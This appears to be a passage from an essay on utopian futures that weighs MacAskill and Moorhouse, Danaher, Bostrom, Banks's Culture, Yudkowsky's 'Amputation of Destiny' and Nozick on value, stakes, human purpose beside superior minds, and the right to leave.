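The two philosophers compare futures using gambles. One future is twice as good as another if a gamble with equal chances of the first and of extinction in a few hundred years is as good as getting the second for certain. Most people would surely choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10 per cent chance of the best possible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction, which implies that they think common-sense utopia is more than a tenth as good as the best future. Forethought reports that the philosophers share this intuition but think it is mistaken.

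Their first reason is that a society can be comfortable and still make terrible moral mistakes. Rich countries today keep billions of animals in misery on factory farms. A future society might make similar mistakes about artificial minds, how many people to create, or what to do with space. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a society's scores on these matters multiply together. A society that scored 80 per cent on each of ten matters would then score only about 11 per cent overall. To reach 90 per cent overall, it would need about 99 per cent on each.

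Multiplication seems right for some items on the list but wrong for others. If nobody in a future society were conscious, it would hardly matter how well the society treated them otherwise. But banned goods are also on the list, and a society that foolishly banned one harmless pleasure would lose that pleasure and keep its friendships, music and science.

The second reason is scale. For utilitarians of the kind Trammell described, who always want more happy minds, a future that used the resources of a single star would achieve less than a hundred-billionth of what our galaxy allows. People who think there is a limit to how good a future can be are not necessarily easier to satisfy. If they count good and bad things separately, each up to a limit, then on one natural way of adding them up, a future falls well short of the best even if only one part in 10²² of its resources goes to something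 bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some views would count common-sense utopia as nearly ideal, but they find those views implausible for other reasons.

If value has no limit, contests over resources could matter enormously even when everybody is comfortable. People who want to fill distant galaxies could perhaps take them and leave the Earth to those who prefer a quiet life. That bargain fails when two groups both want the galaxies, one for huge numbers of modestly happy minds and the other for a few ecstatic ones. If ten such groups of equal strength shared the galaxies equally, each would get a tenth of what it wanted. If value has no limit, each group would find a one-in-ten chance of controlling everything exactly as good, so only the expected losses from fighting would deter them from war.

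Most people have smaller ambitions, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument gives them little reason to be dissatisfied with common-sense utopia. It gives them a stronger reason to leave some decisions open, because a society that rushes to settle distant galaxies may be unable to correct its mistakes.

### How much should losing hurt?

Danaher's case for games starts from the view that work is bad for most people most of the time, often in ways they don't notice. He also worries that automation outside work will make people passive, receiving benefits but achieving nothing themselves. Becoming cyborgs might help them keep up, but according to the Dublin Review of Books, he thinks they would depend too much on technology and still have to work.

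He also fears that people would compete for implants as they now compete for degrees. That is a good objection to implants that mainly help people get jobs, but other implants could do some good without setting off a race. For example, the artist Neil Harbisson, who was born colour-blind, hears colours through a device in his skull that turns light into sound, and nobody else loses anything by it.

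In a review of Danaher's book *Automation and Utopia* that shares its title, Pitts explains that life in the virtual utopia would be full of real friendships and moral choices, but the stakes would be relatively inconsequential, with nobody fighting to survive or to dominate others. Even a chess club could be part of this utopia, since Danaher doesn't use "virtual" to mean that everyone would wear a headset.

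The weakness is that the world outside the games would still have high stakes. Pitts complains that Danaher doesn't explain what would protect the players from the people who own or run the simulations. Danaher assumes that people without jobs will have enough to live on, perhaps from a basic income. But someone has to pay that income, and someone decides how much electricity the games receive. Losing at cards would matter little, but if all the players lost an argument with the owner of the computers, they might lose everything at once, and they would no longer have the bargaining power their work once gave them.

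The Culture keeps the stakes low by making it very difficult to hurt anybody. It has no laws, and people who behave badly mostly just stop being invited to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and given a "slap-drone", a small robot that follows them for the rest of their life to make sure they never kill again. People who long to rule can play elaborate games of conquest, some so absorbing that the player forgets the outside world exists.

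Even so, losing can hurt. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a famous player called Gurgeh cheats to avoid losing to an adolescent girl, although he has no money at stake and already owns everything he could want.

### The climber who changes her mind

Some people want losing to hurt much more than that, like the climbers who would enter Bostrom's no-rescue zones. The hard case is a climber who begs for help from the bottom of a crevasse. *Book Review* asks whether it should be legal to offer climbs without even a safe word, and leaves the question open.

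The argument for ignoring the climber's call for help is that she wanted a real risk, and a risk she can cancel isn't quite real. Other climbers want the same thing, and if the machines rescue her, they will know they would be rescued too. But she agreed to the danger when she expected to survive, and she now knows much more about what dying there is like. Rescuing her harms nobody directly. Suppose a thousand people make the climb, ten fall and would die without help, and nine of them call for it. Refusing them all would mean nine extra deaths to make the other climbers' achievement feel more genuine.

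A safe word seems the better rule, and it would remove less of the danger than it appears to. Boxers can give up during a fight, but some still die. A climber who hits her head has no time to say anything. People who want more danger than a safe word allows could choose a mountain where most falls kill at once.

Zones that alter people's minds are harder to defend. Alexander imagines erasing someone's knowledge and reducing their IQ to 100 so that they can have blind faith again, or letting someone live as Napoleon for a century with no memory of any other life. The person living as Napoleon couldn't use a safe word, because he wouldn't know he needed one. Someone outside would have to decide whether events like the retreat from Moscow were still part of what he had asked for.

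Napoleon also needs soldiers. If the soldiers in the simulation are conscious, thousands of them freeze so that one person can have an exciting life, and if they aren't, he spends a hundred years commanding characters who feel nothing. A similar problem arises in Alexander's other example, a farming village where people go hungry if the corn fails. The adults have chosen that life, but their children haven't. Letting the children leave when they grew up would respect their choice, but it wouldn't help any who starved before then.

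### Side characters

People in the Culture consider their neighbours equals, but no human is the equal of a Mind. Banks writes that the humans aboard a starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He also thinks people hate feeling useless nearly as much as feeling exploited. The Culture's solution is Contact, an organisation that tries to improve less advanced civilisations and lets everyone at home feel useful by proxy.

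Yudkowsky thinks this fails. In *Amputation of Destiny*, he compares the Culture to Narnia, where four children supposedly defeat the White Witch but the lion Aslan does nearly all the work. He thinks the humans of the Culture, like the children, are side characters in their own story, because a Mind could do anything they do better and faster. He adds that good works can't justify their lives either, since one day there will be nobody left to rescue. He asks readers whether they would prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds above them.

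Many people would probably prefer a future without the Minds, but they might gain less than they expect. If the Minds vanished and the Culture's thirty trillion citizens shared control equally, each would have a thirty-trillionth of it. Humanity would again be the main character, but hardly any individual would be. Most people today have almost no influence on history, yet they don't seem to think their lives belong to somebody else. Yudkowsky's complaint that humans are no longer the main characters is stronger when it concerns smaller things, such as a village doctor's need to be the person her patients call.

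A commenter under the post suggests that humans would stay useful through trade. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, while a human can make one of either. The Mind gives up two gadgets for every widget it makes, and the human gives up only one. So together they produce slightly more if the human makes widgets, even though the Mind is better at making both. This is the usual economic argument for trade between rich and poor countries.

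Another commenter replies that it works only if supporting the human takes nothing from the Mind. If the food, space and energy that support the human could support a second Mind instead, two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, while one Mind and one human could make only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Trade could therefore give people a living while they own land or energy that the Minds want, but it gives the Minds no reason to let people keep that land or energy.

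### Three remedies

One remedy is to enhance people until they are equals. Yudkowsky finds it obvious that people in the Culture ought to grow into Minds over time, and odd that they stay much the same for four hundred years and die. The main objection is that somebody would get there first. One of his readers points out that among six billion people, at least one will want to become a Mind immediately. If that person's ability doubled every month, a year's head start would make them 4,096 times as able as the next person to begin, and they could stop everyone else from following. To prevent this, some authority would have to limit how fast people grow, and the reader finds it strange to restrict one person's intelligence because others aren't ready for it.

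Kelly's protopia has a slower version of the same problem, because small gains are reassuring only if they reach everyone at roughly the same rate. Suppose two groups start from the same level, and one improves by 1 per cent a year and the other by 2 per cent. Both are better off every year, which is all that protopia requires. But the second group will be at about 2.7 times the first group's level after a century, and about 140 times after five centuries.

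Even if everybody did grow at the same rate, they would end up as very powerful equals. That would remove the danger of domination, but it is the same situation that worries people who expect endless contests.

A second remedy is to keep superior minds out of human affairs. Yudkowsky suggests keeping them off the "local playing field", and would prefer the first superintelligence not to be conscious, so that it would be a tool rather than another character. But anything able to keep other superior minds away must itself be superior. One reader argues that the Culture's humans need the Minds for this reason, because without them some ambitious human would eventually seize power.

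The guard would also face the climber's problem every day. If it knows how to cure a child's leukaemia, it must either do so and leave the doctors with a minor role again, or let the child die to preserve their sense of purpose. The best compromise is probably a guard that treats fatal diseases but leaves people to manage their own schools, quarrels and marriages. It would still have to decide which troubles were serious enough for it to step in, which would give it a good deal of power over people's lives.

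The third remedy is to give each person companions suited to them. In *Friendship Is Optimal*, CelestAI could keep everyone company itself, but people might resent spending eternity with someone better than they are at everything. So it creates friends who are full people, with about the same abilities and moral importance as the person they are made for. A reader of *Amputation of Destiny* similarly proposes creating new people who care little about status, so that everyone alive today could be the most impressive person they know.

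Surrounding people with companions built to admire them would solve the problem of rank for the people being admired. But if each hero had a thousand admirers, only one mind in 1,001 would be a hero, and the rest would be side characters built to enjoy that role. They might be perfectly happy, as Hanson expects of his copied workers. But a friend who couldn't have disliked you is less valuable, and it seems wrong to create people mainly to admire somebody else. The scheme would be easier to accept if the companions could leave, but then some heroes would lose admirers.

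People could combine parts of these remedies. Some might grow at an agreed pace, while others lived in places that superior minds seldom entered. Yudkowsky would let people now alive remain the main characters for a while, and suggests that minds born later could have emotions that don't make them feel overshadowed. Creating new minds with such emotions seems better than removing pride from people who already have it.

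### The right to leave

Anyone can leave the Culture, but they can't take its technology with them. The Culture's Contact section follows those who want to set themselves up as gods on some backward planet, to make sure they don't start with too great an advantage over the locals. Leaving therefore works well for people who find the Culture dull but does little for those who want to rule.

Nozick made the right to leave part of his definition of utopia. He called a world stable if its members can't imagine another they would rather live in. Since people disagree about what makes a life good, no single world is likely to be stable for everyone, so the nearest thing to utopia is a framework in which people can build and join many worlds. The framework can accommodate communities that are content to let others live differently and communities that try to convert their neighbours by argument,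 but not those that want to convert people by force. *What is Utopia?* points out that excluding this last group means taking sides about what a good life is. That seems a minor drawback, since nearly everyone's plans depend on a rule against such force.

Unequal minds are a bigger problem for Nozick. Everyone has the right to leave, so a community survives only if its most valuable members also want to stay. He saw that if someone imagined a world that served only themselves, the others would leave it for one of their own. Among people of roughly similar ability, this protects the weak from exploitation. But a superintelligence might gain nothing from human company, and it could then leave and take its talents with it. Humans would be free to live among themselves, but they could live in the Culture only if the Minds enjoyed having them.

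People also need to be able to want to leave. *What is Utopia?* gives the example of a dancer whose mother drilled the ambition into her from childhood. A world where she dances may not be best for her, even if she says it is. The Minds designed the Culture's language, Marain, to shape how its speakers think, and Gurgeh's personality changes when he spends a long time speaking another language. If the Culture's thirty trillion people have no wish to leave, that may be because the society is good or because their language shapes what they want. Some can't leave at all, such as farm animals, small children and Napoleon's soldiers. A world could be stable in Nozick's sense and still contain the kind of moral catastrophe that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear.

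### Who guards the borders?

CelestAI is a singleton, since nobody else has any power. The Culture is harder to classify, and Damnjanović (2023), in *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, calls its social and political structure "somewhat unclear". A single Mind usually runs each Orbital, but the Culture as a whole is a loose federation that shares the galaxy with dozens of other major civilisations.

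Banks thought that conditions in space favour this arrangement. An army can surround a rebellious town, but self-sufficient ships and habitats can leave, and an empire that destroys them loses whatever they produced. He described the result as "socialism within, anarchy without". He wasn't much troubled by machines that copy themselves without limit, because he thought most advanced minds would find the idea boring and would deal with an occasional outbreak by altering the machine's software and making friends with it. This is a hopeful answer to Schwitzgebel and Carlsmith, but it works only if the friendly minds arrive while they are still stronger than the copying machines.

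Having several independent powers also means occasional wars. The New Atlantis notes that the fight against the Idirans destroyed fifty-three planets and half a dozen stars. Contact also secretly encouraged a movement for equality among a people with a rigid caste system, and started a civil war that killed billions. Jacobs concludes that a utopia without internal struggles will always need external enemies. The novels are weak evidence for this, because novelists need conflict for their plots, but they do suggest that Banks didn't think greater intelligence would prevent terrible miscalculations.

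Nozick's framework and Alexander's archipelago both need an authority to stop one community from invading another. That authority could do much less than CelestAI does and leave people to run their own lives, but it would have to be stronger than any community it might have to restrain. Common-sense utopia could have such an authority or rely on treaties between several powers. Protopia assumes that no one is in overall charge, which makes it easier to start from where we are but gives it no way to restrain a group that suddenly pulls ahead.

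If Banks is right that no empire in space can hold on to a habitat full of peaceful dissidents, then no authority can easily reach a habitat whose rulers torture the people inside, and those people may have no ship to escape in.
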